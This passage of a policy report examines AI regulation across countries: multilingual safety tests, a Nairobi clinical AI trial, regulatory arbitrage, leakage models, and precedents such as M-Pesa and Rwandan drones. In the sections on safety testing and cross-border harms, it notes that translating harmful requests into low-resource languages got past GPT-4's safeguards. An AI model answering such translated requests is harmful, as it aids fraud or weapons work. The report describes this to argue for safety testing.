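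Both exercises also tested whether another AI model could replace human judges. In the agent test, the two AI judges disagreed with people on 15% to 41% of tasks, depending on the judge and the language. They were usually too lenient, and disagreement was highest in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Automated judging is the cheapest way to test many languages, but it seems to work worst in some of the languages for which human testers are hardest to find. Adan and colleagues point out that no Indian institute took part, although Telugu and Hindi are Indian languages.

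Newer studies disagree about whether models are still less safe in languages with little training data. *ROK-FORTRESS* (2026) repeats an older test, MultiJail, on 13 models released in 2025 and 2026. The original test found a large gap, but in the repeat, the frontier models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google gave unsafe answers in Bengali, Swahili and Javanese about as often as in English, Chinese, Italian and Vietnamese, with a difference of less than one percentage point. Some open-weight models, including Llama 4 and Qwen 3, were slightly safer in the languages with less data.

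*A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) tested Llama-3.1-8B, a smaller and older open-weight model. The model gave no unsafe answers to 75 harmful prompts in English, but it gave 35 unsafe answers to 375 prompts in Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog. At that rate of 9.3%, we would expect about seven unsafe answers in English. A 2023 test got GPT-4 to answer harmful requests 79% of the time by translating them into languages with little data, but the two tests used different models and methods, so the lower rate in the newer test does not measure progress. Software did the translating and judging in the newer test, and no Yoruba speaker checked the Yoruba results.

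Models may also fail to refuse harmful requests because they handle the language poorly. In *SomaliBench Eval* (2026), several open-weight models refused fewer harmful requests in Somali than in English, often because their answers were too unclear to count as either refusing or helping. For example, Aya-23-8B complied with 17% of the English prompts but only 4% of the Somali ones. A model like this gives criminals little help in Somali, and it is also unlikely to be much use to patients.

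Azime, Alabi and colleagues (2026), in *AfriGuard*, found the same pattern in ten African languages, using prompts built around local situations and checked by native speakers. They also tested filters, which are separate models that sort safe prompts from unsafe ones. Nearly half of the filters scored 53% or less on a measure that combines missed threats and false alarms. Guessing would score about 50%, since about half of the prompts were safe. Training can reduce this weakness. After training on the new data, the team's own small filters did about as well as models up to 30 times larger.

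MultiJail's prompts are translated from English, so a model could pass that test and still miss a threat that refers to a local ethnic conflict. A separate Singaporean exercise with testers from nine countries, described in the *Global Index on Responsible AI* (2026), addressed this problem by using cultural biases specific to the region. Attacks in that exercise succeeded more often in Asia-Pacific languages than in English.

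Accuracy also varies by language. *HealMed* (2026) presents a test of 1,000 medical questions in nine languages, built with help from 23 physicians and other medical experts. Across 14 models, average accuracy on questions with fixed answers was 15.4 percentage points lower in Swahili than in English and 28.9 points lower in Zulu. The five proprietary models, which included GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.8, scored only 1.9 to 5.5 points lower in the three languages with less data (Thai, Swahili and Zulu) than in languages with plenty. They scored between 79% and 84% in those three languages, while none of the open-source or specialised medical models scored above 60%.

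The language gap therefore now seems to depend mainly on which model is used. A clinic with little money or an unreliable connection may prefer an open-weight model that it can run on its own computer, but that model could fail much more often than the best available systems. A rule requiring sellers to test a medical product in the languages its patients speak would address this.

### AI Consult in Nairobi

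Penda Health, a network of private clinics in Nairobi, is the best-documented case of careful adoption in a country without a general AI law. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a one-year internship. Penda's tool, AI Consult, uses OpenAI's model GPT-4o to review the clinician's notes during a visit. A green light means no concern, a yellow one offers advice that the clinician may ignore, and a red one shows an alert that the clinician has to read before continuing. The clinician still makes every decision.

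*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 patient visits at 15 clinics, where about half of the 106 clinicians had the AI tool. Independent physicians read visit notes with patients' names removed and looked for errors. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. The tool avoided one diagnostic error for every 18.1 visits, which implies that the physicians found such errors in about a third of visits without it. The same calculation implies treatment errors in more than half of those visits. When error rates are this high, a tool that makes mistakes could still reduce errors overall.

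The study has important limits. Several of its authors work for Penda or OpenAI. The physicians saw only the notes, so some of the improvement may come from better notes rather than better care. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group said they were not feeling better, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Agweyu and colleagues then ran a randomised trial at 16 Penda clinics between April and July 2025, with 103 clinical officers and 9,691 patients. Experts judged that treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the margin of error runs from 45% lower to 8% higher, so the result is consistent with either a modest benefit or none. A panel again rated the notes, diagnoses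 and treatment plans as better with the tool.

Treatment failure was rare in both groups, so the trial had little chance of detecting an improvement. Two weeks is also too short for some benefits to appear. Michigan Public (2026) interviewed a clinical officer, Njeri, who credits the tool with helping her notice a baby's possible heart defect, which a specialist later confirmed. She said she would otherwise have sent the child home. A missed heart defect might not have shown up within 14 days, though one case cannot show how often the tool helps in this way.

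The trial also shows that the checks are imperfect. The panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged the advice somewhat or clearly unsafe or inappropriate in 4.2% of them. Clinicians ignored the advice in 23% of cases, and the panel thought that only 28% of their decisions on whether to follow it were justified. Reviewers did not link any of the 33 hospital admissions and deaths during the trial to the tool, but Agweyu and colleagues warn that the trial was too small to detect rare harms. They estimate that detecting modest differences in hospital admissions and deaths would require more than 100,000 patients.

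Penda had done much of what a strict law might have required. Its staff audited 100 cases from an earlier version, tried to make the new version fail before release and adjusted the alerts after too many appeared. For the first study, Penda had approval from Kenya's health ministry, its Digital Health Agency, Nairobi County and an ethics committee. Its clinics also already had electronic records and regular clinical audits. The two studies are good evidence that careful adoption ahead of AI law can reduce errors, and weaker evidence that it makes patients healthier. They do not show that a clinic would get the same result from a similar tool without these checks. Kenyan clinicians generally write their notes in English, so the studies also provide little evidence of how the tool would perform in Swahili.

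### Harms that cross borders

Some AI failures harm people only in the country where the system is used. Examples include a medical chatbot that recommends the wrong dose, a hiring program that wrongly rejects applicants, and a welfare system that cuts off a family's payments. Kenya's rules on medical chatbots, for instance, do not make Swedish patients less safe. The people harmed live under the government that chose the rules, and they can demand better ones, at least if they can vote or sue.

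Fraud is different, because a gang in one country can use AI to write messages or imitate voices that deceive people in another. Cyberattacks cross borders just as easily. The victims have no say over the rules where the attacker works, and their government has a direct interest in those rules. Criminal law, police cooperation and the safeguards inside the model matter more here than the rules for hospitals or employers, since a gang would ignore a duty to test its chatbot. Average adoption matters less, because a few skilled criminals can do a great deal of damage even if hardly anyone else in their country uses AI.

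Weak safeguards in one language are also a problem for people who do not speak it. Anyone with translation software can translate a harmful request into Yoruba and translate the answer back, which is roughly how the 2023 test got past GPT-4's safeguards. *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, treats translation and mixing languages as possible ways to get help with weapons and serious cyberattacks. Rich countries therefore have a selfish reason to pay for safety testing in languages that few of their citizens speak.

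Systemic failure can also cross borders, because organisations in many countries rely on the same few models. Suppose two banks in different countries each use AI to screen payments, and each system fails on one day in 100. If the failures are unrelated, both systems fail together on only one day in 10,000, and customers can usually pay through the other bank. If both banks use the same model and a faulty update causes every failure, both systems fail together on one day in 100. Each country's regulator might approve its own bank's system and still miss the shared weakness.

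Local harm can matter in other countries when their clinics use the same model. Brazil, for example, would have a reason to want incident reports from Kenya, but not to decide which chatbots Kenyan clinics may use.

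## Does AI activity move to places with lighter rules?

Some AI activity moves when rules tighten, but few cases are well documented, and most leading AI developers have stayed in places that now have binding rules. The effect on safety depends on how companies respond. A company that moves its test cars to another state moves the danger there too, while one that stops selling a medical chatbot in a strict country removes both the danger and the benefit for people in that country.

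### Five routes around a national rule

Regulatory arbitrage in AI can take at least five forms, and a national regulator has much more power over some than over others.

A company can relocate its head office, laboratory or test site. In a United Nations University article, Marwala compares such moves to merchants docking a few miles down the coast to avoid a king's tax. A government can rarely stop a company from leaving, but it can bar the company's products unless they meet its standards, a rule called a market-access condition. The condition protects the government's residents as customers, but does nothing for people who live near the new test site.

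A company can also stay where it is and launch first where the rules are light. Waymo, the self-driving car company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, opened a driverless taxi service to the public around Phoenix, Arizona, in 2020, but did not open it to everyone in San Francisco until 2024. Phoenix also has wide roads and dry weather, so light rules were probably not the only reason Waymo launched there first. California could not have stopped the Arizona launch, but it could learn from it if someone published the failures.

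A company can legally withhold a product from a market with strict rules, and regulators cannot force it to sell there. A government that wants the product can only make its rules clearer or cheaper to follow.

A country's regulator has some power over a company that serves users there remotely, meaning over the internet and without a local office. It can fine the company, order internet providers to block the service or tell app stores to remove it, although some users will get around a block with software that hides their location. These measures work best against a company that has staff, revenue or a reputation to lose in the country. The EU's market is large enough for it to use them. In September 2026 it brought ChatGPT, which OpenAI develops in San Francisco, under its law on large online services, as Stan (2026) explains in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*.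 The decision covers only the part of ChatGPT that searches the web.

Open-weight models are the hardest for regulators to control. Once people have copies of a model, a regulator has no service to block and often no company to fine. Weights can also spread without the developer's consent. In March 2023, copies of LLaMA, which Meta had shared with selected researchers, leaked online, and other people soon built new models from it. According to figures in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, developers released 65.7% of new foundation models openly in 2023, up from 44.4% in 2022. Regulators can still oversee hospitals and banks that use such a model, but have little hope of controlling a fraudster with a downloaded copy. Even if the developer's home government blocks a release, users can turn to a similar model from another country.

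### What leakage does to total harm

When one country's rules reduce harm there, leakage is the part of that harm that reappears elsewhere because activity moved. Suppose two imaginary neighbours, Arden and Belmar, each have 100 AI deployments, such as chatbots in clinics. Each deployment causes 1.0 unit of harm a year under light rules and 0.4 under strict ones. If both countries have light rules, total harm is 200 units a year. If Arden adopts strict rules and no deployments move, its harm falls from 100 to 40 and the total falls to 140.

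If 30 of Arden's deployments move to Belmar, the 70 that stay cause 28 units of harm and the 130 now in Belmar cause 130, for a total of 158. The strict rules still prevent 42 units of harm, compared with 60 if nothing had moved. Harm in Arden falls by 72 units, but 30 of those reappear in Belmar, a leakage rate of about 42%.

| Arden's rules and the companies' response | Harm in Arden | Harm in Belmar | Total |
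|---|---|---|---|
| Light rules, as in Belmar | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Strict rules, nothing moves | 40 | 100 | 140 |
| Strict rules, 30 deployments relocate to Belmar | 28 | 130 | 158 |
| Strict rules, 30 serve Arden remotely and ignore them | 58 | 100 | 158 |
| Strict rules, 30 shut down | 28 | 100 | 128 |
| Strict rules, 30 relocate and cause 1.5 each | 28 | 145 | 173 |

Relocation and remote service produce the same total here, but they hurt different people. When companies serve Arden from abroad and ignore its rules, people in Arden are hurt and may complain. When companies relocate, people in Belmar are hurt instead, so Arden's statistics make its law look more successful than it is. Shutting down produces the lowest total only because the table leaves out benefits, such as the injuries a good medical chatbot prevents.

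Strict rules in Arden can increase total harm only if deployments that move to Belmar do more harm there than they did in Arden under the old rules. If they do the same harm, the total would only return to 200 even if all 100 moved. They might do more harm in Belmar because it has fewer inspectors or because a chatbot works badly in its language. Suppose each deployment that moves causes 1.5 units of harm there. Each move then replaces 0.4 units in Arden with 1.5 in Belmar, adding 1.1 to the total. Starting from 140, the total gets back to 200 once about 55 of the 100 have moved. If the harm were 2.0 units, it would take about 38.

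### The race to the bottom

Belmar's government might welcome the extra deployments. Suppose each one is worth 4 units a year to its host country in jobs, taxes and useful services, before subtracting the harm. Each country nets 300 units if both have light rules and 360 if both have strict rules. But if only Arden is strict and 30 deployments move to Belmar, Belmar nets 390 and Arden 252. Each government does better with light rules whatever the other does, so both end up with 300 when they could have had 360.

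This trap disappears if companies are less mobile. If only 10 deployments moved, a strict Arden next to a lightly regulated Belmar would get 324, more than the 300 it would get from light rules. Belmar would get 330, and could raise that to 360 by becoming strict too. The trap also disappears if 30 deployments move but each is worth only 2 units. A race to the bottom is therefore most likely when activity moves easily and brings in a lot of money relative to the harm it does locally. It is also likely in Smuha's case of products made only for export, where the harm falls abroad.

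A race can start before any company has left a country, because governments only need to fear that a rival will get ahead. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the resulting argument that a country should win the AI race first and regulate afterwards. Abiri points out that this makes sense only if the winner's lead lasts, safety rules slow companies down enough to matter, and being ahead adds more to a country's security than hasty deployment takes away.

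Abiri's strongest evidence concerns whether a lead lasts. On Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from different models, the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one shrank from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. In 2024 the United States had about ten times as much AI computing capacity as China and attracted $109 billion in private AI investment, compared with China's $9.3 billion. If the lead shrank despite those advantages, giving up safety rules for a little more speed doesn't seem worthwhile. The main objection is that if AI systems take over much of the work of AI research, a lead of a few months could start to grow instead of shrinking.

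The evidence that rules do little to slow companies comes mostly from outside AI, particularly environmental regulation. Abiri's claim that hasty deployment weakens security rests partly on forecasts, for example that AI models will help small groups make biological weapons. But it also follows from how short a country's lead is, because if a rival gets the same abilities within months, a country that dropped its safeguards has gained little and still faces the risks.

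Politicians have argued that strict rules put their country at a disadvantage in AI. When President Trump revoked the Biden order on AI safety, his administration said the order's requirements threatened American technological leadership. Senator Ted Cruz said the way to beat China was to out-innovate it rather than burden developers with European-style rules. China's regulator dropped a plan to require a licence for every generative AI service when it finalised its 2023 rules, but kept the security assessments and algorithm registration.

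These examples show governments loosening rules, or at least softening drafts, because of competition, but they do not show a general race to the bottom. China, South Korea and California have all added binding AI rules since 2023, although the EU has postponed some of its own. If fear of losing business were the main influence on governments, we would expect much less new regulation.

### When strict rules spread

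Strict rules can also spread through the Brussels Effect, in which companies apply one market's rules worldwide. After the EU required USB-C charging sockets, Apple switched its phones to them worldwide. Anu Bradford, the law professor who coined the term, argues that this happens only when the strict market is large, its government is willing to set strict rules and able to enforce them, and its customers can't move away from the rules. Making several versions of the product must also cost companies more than applying the strict standard everywhere.

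Training a frontier model is very expensive, so a developer is unlikely to train a separate one for Europe. If the EU requires safety tests or documentation for the model itself, users elsewhere may benefit too. But a company can easily add a warning label or an age check, or switch off a feature, in just one country. Rules on how a model is built are therefore likely to spread further than rules on how a product behaves.

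Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold combine these possibilities in a model of how governments and companies respond to one another. A government decides whether to regulate. If it does, companies comply or try to evade the rules. If they try to evade them, the government either steps up enforcement, for instance by applying its law to companies abroad, or tolerates the evasion. Companies can also leave the market. A country may end up with no regulation, with compliance, with a mixture of compliance and evasion, or with some products unavailable.

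At the global level, their model also has four possible outcomes:

- **Multiple local regimes.** Countries keep different rules and put up with some evasion. This works best when complying is cheap and companies gain little from selling one identical product everywhere.
- **International harmonisation.** Governments agree on common rules because the differences have become too costly. Competition authorities moved in this direction on merger reviews, since one country could block a large international merger. Harmonisation is slower where rules affect national security.
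- **Unilateral imposition.** This is the Brussels Effect, and it requires that other powerful governments do not push back.
- **Global fragmentation.** Governments insist on their own systems, whatever the cost, and companies build separate products or give up some markets.

Lancieri et al. consider harmonisation and a Brussels Effect unlikely for AI in the short to medium term, because governments connect AI with economic and military power. They expect countries to protect their independence in areas such as computing infrastructure and training data, but to cooperate where the benefits are clear. The mix of new, delayed and revoked rules since 2023 fits this forecast fairly well, although a forecast of partial fragmentation and selective cooperation is hard to disprove.

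Lancieri and his co-authors worry most that countries will harmonise around weak rules because companies have persuaded them to. A company may not have to move if it can get a regulator to change its rules or enforce them gently. Lancieri and his co-authors say that technology companies have done this with Ireland's privacy regulator, and that the French AI developer Mistral has partly done so in the EU. A threat to leave can therefore help a company even if the company would never carry it out.

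### Uber's self-driving cars in Arizona

In December 2016, Uber began carrying passengers in self-driving cars in San Francisco without a state testing permit. California revoked the cars' registrations but offered to let Uber continue if it applied for the same permit as about twenty other companies, according to The Drive, a motoring site. Uber refused, and the next day it loaded its cars onto a truck to Arizona (Kokalitcheva, 2016, *Uber's Self-Driving Cars Are Headed to This State*).

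Arizona advertised its light rules. The Arizona Department of Transportation said in its *Statement on Uber relocating self-driving vehicle testing to Arizona* (2016) that there were "no special permits or licensing required". Governor Doug Ducey welcomed Uber's cars and accused California of putting "the brakes on innovation", according to WABE's *Arizona Governor Helped Make State ‘Wild West’ For Driverless Cars*. The local news site This Is Tucson reported that he also promised public safety would not suffer, although the state had not yet adopted rules for self-driving cars.

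On 18 March 2018, one of Uber's test cars hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reported in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) that the software detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the crash but never identified her as a pedestrian. Uber had switched off the car's original emergency braking and relied on the operator in the driver's seat to step in, but the operator was looking at her phone. The NTSB gave the operator's inattention as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor safety practices, the pedestrian's own behaviour and Arizona's insufficient oversight as contributing factors.

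Uber's move is a clear case of regulatory arbitrage, and a woman died in the more lightly regulated state, but we cannot conclude that California's permit would have saved her. California required trained operators, earlier tests in controlled conditions and crash reports, which might have made Uber more careful. But it did not require a second person in the car, and an operator there could also have looked at her phone. Uber also got a California permit in March 2017, less than three months after it left, so it had not given up on the state.

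Ducey suspended Uber's tests eight days after the crash, but other companies could still test the way Uber had. As of November 2019, Arizona still did not require companies testing with a person in the car to submit a safety plan. The NTSB recommended that the state require one and have experts review it. In April 2018, California extended its rules to allow tests with nobody in the car, but only with a permit, continuous remote monitoring and extensive earlier testing.

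Pennsylvania changed the most. Uber had also been testing in Pittsburgh, where the state had no guidance for testing. In July 2018, Pennsylvania published guidance covering operator training, fatigue and inattention. Members of the group that wrote it told the NTSB that the Tempe crash had strongly influenced them. Applying for a permit was voluntary, but all six companies testing in the state applied, and officials asked each for more information before approving its application. When Uber resumed testing there in December 2018, it put two people in each car and limited speeds to 25 miles per hour.

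A death in one state led another to tighten its rules, the opposite of a race to the bottom. California's stricter system did not drive the industry away either. By January 2019 the state had issued 62 permits for tests with a person in the car. Companies had good reasons to stay, including Silicon Valley's engineers and investors, and a permit was cheap compared with moving a whole laboratory. But Uber could easily move a few cars to Arizona because it already operated there and the state wanted them.

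### AI products kept out of Europe

In late April 2026, the American company OpenEvidence withdrew its free chatbot, which doctors use to search medical research, from the EU and the UK. In its notice, reproduced by the Spanish site HLRnet in *OpenEvidence* (2026), the company cited "mounting regulatory uncertainty regarding the treatment of AI systems" and named the EU's AI Act "among other rules".

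OpenEvidence blamed regulation for ending access in the UK and EU, but its explanation is incomplete. The AI Act does not apply in the UK, and its duties for high-risk systems had not yet started in the EU. The company cited uncertainty and did not say that any particular duty was too expensive. A public complaint can also put pressure on regulators, and the notice invited users to "make their voice heard", according to Telecare Aware's *OpenEvidence app access terminated in the UK and EU*.

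Leaving Europe probably cost the company little. Telecare Aware reports that 40% of American doctors use the product on an average day and that it attracts advertising money from drug companies, and expects the withdrawal to do little harm to its growth. The size of the European market matters less to a company that earns most of its money elsewhere. This is one reason the Brussels Effect may hold for Apple's phones but not for a specialised AI product.

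Five months later, OpenEvidence announced that it would work with Anthropic to reach doctors in low- and middle-income countries in Africa and Asia, as Landi (2026) reported in *OpenEvidence partners with Anthropic, Penn Medicine to expand physician access to AI*. This does not clearly show a company moving from strict countries to lightly regulated ones, because a pilot with 45 clinicians in Rwanda had begun before the withdrawal, according to Resolve to Save Lives' *45 Rwandan Clinicians Are Helping Shape Medical AI for Low-Resource Setting*. Rwanda's national health agency is a partner in the pilot, and the clinicians report where the AI's answers do not fit local drugs, tests and patients.

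Software also differs from a factory or a test car because a company can offer it in Rwanda without taking it away from Germany. If OpenEvidence would have expanded in Africa anyway, its withdrawal from Europe is closer to the table's "shut down" row than to relocation. European doctors lost a product, but there is no clear evidence that this increased the risk to people elsewhere.

Larger companies have mostly delayed products in Europe. Apple announced in 2024 that it would hold back its AI features from the EU that year, and released them on iPhones there in spring 2025. Anthropic opened its chatbot Claude to the public in the EU in May 2024, ten months after the United States and the UK. Meta said in 2024 that it would not release an image-processing model in the EU, and its licence for the Llama 3.2 models that process images excludes people and companies based there. Because the weights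 can be downloaded, someone in the EU who ignores the licence can still get a copy.

The AI Act was not the main obstacle in every case. Apple blamed the Digital Markets Act, a competition law, and Meta had been in a dispute with European privacy regulators. Companies can also threaten to leave and then stay. In 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company might leave the EU if it could not comply with the AI Act. ChatGPT is still available there, and the EU has since brought its search function under another law. The delays do not seem to have kept Europeans from using AI, since Ireland and France are among the four countries with the highest adoption.

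### Where AI companies locate

Leading AI developers do not seem to cluster where rules are lightest. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are all headquartered in California, one of the few American states with a binding law on frontier models. DeepSeek is in China, which also has binding rules, and Mistral is in Paris, where the EU AI Act applies. The UAE and Singapore have light rules, but neither has a company that competes with the leading American and Chinese developers.

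Most of these companies chose their locations before the AI laws existed, so their staying shows that they are hard to move, but not that new companies ignore rules when deciding where to start. The $109 billion that private investors put into American AI in 2024 doesn't settle the question either. They invested it before Trump revoked Biden's order, so it was not a response to that deregulation. The United States already had lighter rules than the EU, but it also had more investors, computing capacity and experienced engineers.

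Companies cite reasons other than regulation for moving. In 2025, Anthropic warned the American government that a shortage of electricity might force developers to relocate overseas. Regulation could still lead some kinds of companies to move. Marwala notes that large firms can afford lawyers to deal with many different sets of rules, while start-ups often cannot. A small developer of medical AI might therefore have a stronger reason than Google to leave or avoid a country with strict rules.

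Economists have studied for decades whether factories move to "pollution havens", countries with weak environmental rules, and their research offers a rough guide to the size of the effect for AI. A 2017 review by Antoine Dechezleprêtre and Misato Sato, which *Mutually Assured Deregulation* cites, concluded that environmental rules generally have small effects on competitiveness and can encourage cleaner technology. The effects are larger in industries that use a lot of energy or pollute heavily, where complying costs more. When deciding where to operate, most companies care more about workers, customers, suppliers and transport than about the cost of environmental rules.

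Simulations of carbon pricing usually put leakage between about 5% and 25%. If AI rules had the same effect, between 3 and 17 of Arden's 100 deployments would move, and total harm would be between 142 and 150, compared with 140 if nothing moved, so strict rules would keep most of their benefit. The comparison may overstate how much AI activity would relocate, because some carbon leakage happens when lower demand in strict countries makes fuel cheaper elsewhere, and this has no close counterpart in AI.

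The comparison with steel could also understate how much AI activity moves. A steel company has to build a new plant before it can produce steel abroad, while an AI company can serve a new country almost immediately. Laboratories and data centres are more like steel plants, but a small team with a downloaded model can work almost anywhere. For open weights, measuring the percentage that moves makes little sense, because copying a model abroad leaves the original where it was.

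## What happened to oversight when earlier technologies spread before rules?

Governments have often let a new technology spread before writing rules for it, with very different results. Under the same central bank, Kenya did this with mobile money, which helped many poor households, and with loan apps, which led to harassment and misuse of personal data. Rwanda started writing drone rules before its first delivery flights but had to rewrite them to fit the service.

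### M-Pesa in Kenya

M-Pesa lets people keep money in a mobile phone account, send it by text message, and deposit or withdraw cash through local agents. Safaricom, the phone company that runs it, took the idea to the Central Bank of Kenya in August 2006. At the time, only 19% of Kenyans had a bank account, according to *Enabling mobile money transfer* (2010), a case study by the Alliance for Financial Inclusion in collaboration with the central bank.

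Kenya's central bank first had to decide whether M-Pesa was a bank. Under the country's Banking Act, a bank takes deposits and lends or invests them at its own risk. In January 2007, the central bank's lawyers concluded that M-Pesa would not do this, because Safaricom would neither lend its customers' money nor pay interest on it. Safaricom would keep the money in a pooled trust account at a commercial bank, and the balance would always match the electronic money in customers' phones. Safaricom could not spend the money in the account, but customers could still lose money if the commercial bank failed.

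This left the central bank without clear authority over M-Pesa. It had a general power to promote safe payment systems, but nobody had tested whether that power covered non-bank companies. The central bank was content to wait for a payments law, but Safaricom wanted more certainty. In February 2007, the acting governor therefore issued a short letter of no objection. Safaricom had to protect customers from fraud and loss, guard against money laundering, keep records for regulators and obey existing law. It launched M-Pesa the following month.

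The central bank could see much of what happened next because Safaricom sent it monthly figures and asked for approval before adding services such as salary payments. The technical checks were less independent, since Consult Hyperion, the consultancy that tested the platform's security, had also developed the software.

M-Pesa grew from 175,000 customers in June 2007 to more than five million by the end of 2008, when it had more customers than all of Kenya's banks combined. The banks complained that its operator, Safaricom, was offering banking services without meeting the obligations banks had to meet. In December 2008, the finance minister, John Michuki, ordered an audit, saying he did not know whether M-Pesa would "end up well". The central bank defended its decision to allow M-Pesa in a newspaper notice the next month.

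The audit led the central bank to examine more closely how people used M-Pesa. It had approved the service for sending money, but 21% of users in a September 2008 survey said they also stored money there. The bank's staff began checking how long money stayed in accounts and how Safaricom handled complaints. A collapse of M-Pesa would have hurt many households, but probably not the banking system. Mobile payments totaled 167 billion shillings in 2008, less than 1% of the amount that passed through the system for large payments between banks.

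Kenya's parliament passed a payments act in 2011, more than four years after mobile money launched there. Detailed regulations on capital, trust deeds, agents, reporting and audits followed in 2014 (Central Bank of Kenya, 2014). By March of that year, Kenya already had 12.5 million active mobile money customers (di Castri, Gidvani and Muthiora, 2014, *Enabling Mobile Money Policies in Kenya*).

The best evidence of M-Pesa's benefits comes from Suri and Jack's *The long-run poverty and gender impacts of mobile money* (2016), which used household surveys from 2008 to 2014 to compare places where many M-Pesa agents opened nearby with places where few did. Among households headed by women, those that gained about six agents within a kilometre consumed 18.5% more per person than those that gained none, and their rate of extreme poverty was 9.2 percentage points lower. The benefits were much smaller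 for households headed by men. Suri and Jack estimate that mobile money lifted 194,000 households, or 2% of Kenyan households, out of extreme poverty.

That national figure is an extrapolation that assumes agents did not favour places that were about to grow richer anyway. Suri and Jack tested this and found no link between the spread of agents and households' earlier circumstances. But they dropped Nairobi from the survey after 2011, and 35% of the households elsewhere had left the survey by 2014.

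All the agents in this comparison opened by 2010, before Parliament passed the payments act. If Kenya had required a law first, poor households would probably have waited years for these gains. The poorest were not the first to benefit, though. In the 2008 survey, 72% of M-Pesa users had a bank account, compared with 36% of non-users, according to PYMNTS's *Mobile Payments go Viral*. Many early users were therefore using M-Pesa in addition to a bank account, not in place of one.

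Brookings' *Transforming the financial services sector in Africa with 4IR technologies* describes Nigeria's mostly bank-led model, in which the central bank decided whether phone companies could offer mobile money at all. In a 2017 World Bank survey, about 73% of adults in Kenya had a mobile money account, compared with about 6% in Nigeria. Nigeria's approach put the service under institutions that the central bank already supervised, but banks there may have had little reason to serve poor rural customers. The countries' phone markets differed as well as their rules. Safaricom dominated the Kenyan market, so most people a customer there might want to pay were on the same network.

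### App lending in Kenya

Mobile money made it much easier to lend small sums to strangers. In the mid-2010s, apps such as Tala and Branch began paying loans into Kenyans' M-Pesa accounts and collecting repayments the same way. Borrowers did not need to visit a bank or offer collateral.

The central bank had little information about this business. App lenders took no deposits, so they fell outside the Banking Act, much as M-Pesa had. The central bank could monitor M-Shwari, a savings and loan service on M-Pesa, because a commercial bank ran it with Safaricom. But independent app lenders could start without a licence or a letter of no objection, and they did not have to report their interest rates or complaints.

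Some lenders copied the contact lists from borrowers' phones, and their debt collectors called relatives and employers to shame people into paying. The Central Bank of Kenya's *Licensing of Digital Credit Providers* (2026) lists high costs, unethical debt collection and abuse of personal information as reasons for introducing licensing. Kenya had passed a data protection law in 2019, but the first commissioner to enforce it did not take office until November 2020.

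Kenya's parliament gave the central bank power to license digital lenders in December 2021, and the detailed rules followed in March 2022, about seven years after lending apps began to spread. Lenders had six months to apply. By the deadline, 288 had applied and only 10 had a licence, according to Central Banking's *Central Bank of Kenya orders digital credit firms to 'cease and desist'*. The central bank ordered lenders that had not applied to stop operating.

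The number of licensed lenders rose to 195 in December 2025, according to Radio Generation's *Central Bank licenses 42 more digital credit providers*, and to 252 in July 2026. The central bank has received more than 800 applications since 2022, so fewer than a third have led to a licence. It says most of the remaining applicants still need to submit documents. By May 2026, licensed lenders had made 8.37 million loans worth 150.56 billion shillings, averaging about 18,000 shillings (roughly 140 US dollars).

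These figures show that the central bank can now see much of the market, but not whether lenders treat borrowers better. To show that, it would need to publish complaints per 100,000 loans over several years and an estimate of how many unlicensed apps still operate. Some borrowers also benefited from quick loans before 2022, for example to pay a hospital bill, and no study like Suri and Jack's weighs those benefits against the harm.

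M-Pesa and the loan apps both operated for years before Parliament passed laws for them, so the delay alone does not explain why M-Pesa went better. The central bank received monthly figures on M-Pesa and approved each expansion, but it learned about the loan apps mostly from public complaints.

### Delivery drones in Rwanda

In 2016, the American company Zipline began delivering blood to Rwandan hospitals by drone. Staff order by phone or message, and the drone drops the package by parachute. A drone now leaves every 50 seconds on average, according to Michigan Public's *They're a world leader in using drones for healthcare* (2026).

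Rwanda's aviation regulator started working on drone rules early. In the presentation *Rwanda's UAS Regulations*, Mutabaruka (2018) says that cheap drones could otherwise have caught it "off-guard". There were no international standards to copy, so its staff began by registering every drone in the country and borrowed from European rules. Mutabaruka dates the first regulations to 2015, while other sources give 2016.

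These regulations did not fit Zipline, because they required pilots to keep their drones in sight. The government got around this by classifying Zipline's drones as state aircraft, according to *Making space for drones* (Lockhart, While and colleagues, 2021). In January 2018, a little over a year after deliveries began, new regulations allowed companies to fly drones beyond the pilot's sight if they had approval from air traffic control and equipment to detect and avoid other aircraft. *Rwanda skies now open for commercial drone flyers* (The EastAfrican, 2018) reported that Zipline's service had been unregulated until then.

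That is true only of the written rules, because the government had a great deal of control over Zipline in practice. It was the company's main customer and helped it get land. *From A to O-Positive* (Amaechi, Cimini and colleagues, 2021) explains that Zipline asks the aviation authority for clearance before each flight, and that both can track the drone and change its course. But Zipline and the government have not published their contract details, so outsiders can't easily judge whether the service is good value. Lockhart and colleagues found that it cost more than delivery by road.

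The drones improved the blood supply. *Last-Mile Delivery in Healthcare*, by Harriet Jeon and colleagues, compares changes at hospitals that had joined the service with changes at hospitals that had not yet joined. Deaths in hospital from severe bleeding after childbirth fell by 51%, and deaths among trauma patients by 30%, according to a summary by Knowledge at Wharton. Hospitals also kept 63% less red blood cell stock and wasted 40% less.

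Deaths fell mostly at hospitals near the drone bases. Those hospitals also gave more transfusions, which makes it more likely that faster blood deliveries caused the fall. Two of the five authors have worked for the Rwandan government, one as head of the department responsible for the blood service, but they also had access to hospital records that few outsiders could have used.

Drones could not make up for everything else that Rwanda's clinics lacked. Michigan Public reported that Noella Mukanoheli, who was pregnant and bleeding heavily, took three hours to reach a doctor, though drones then delivered blood for her within minutes. A health post in the remote town of Ituzi regularly receives vaccines by drone, but its head nurse cannot get oxygen or an ultrasound machine.

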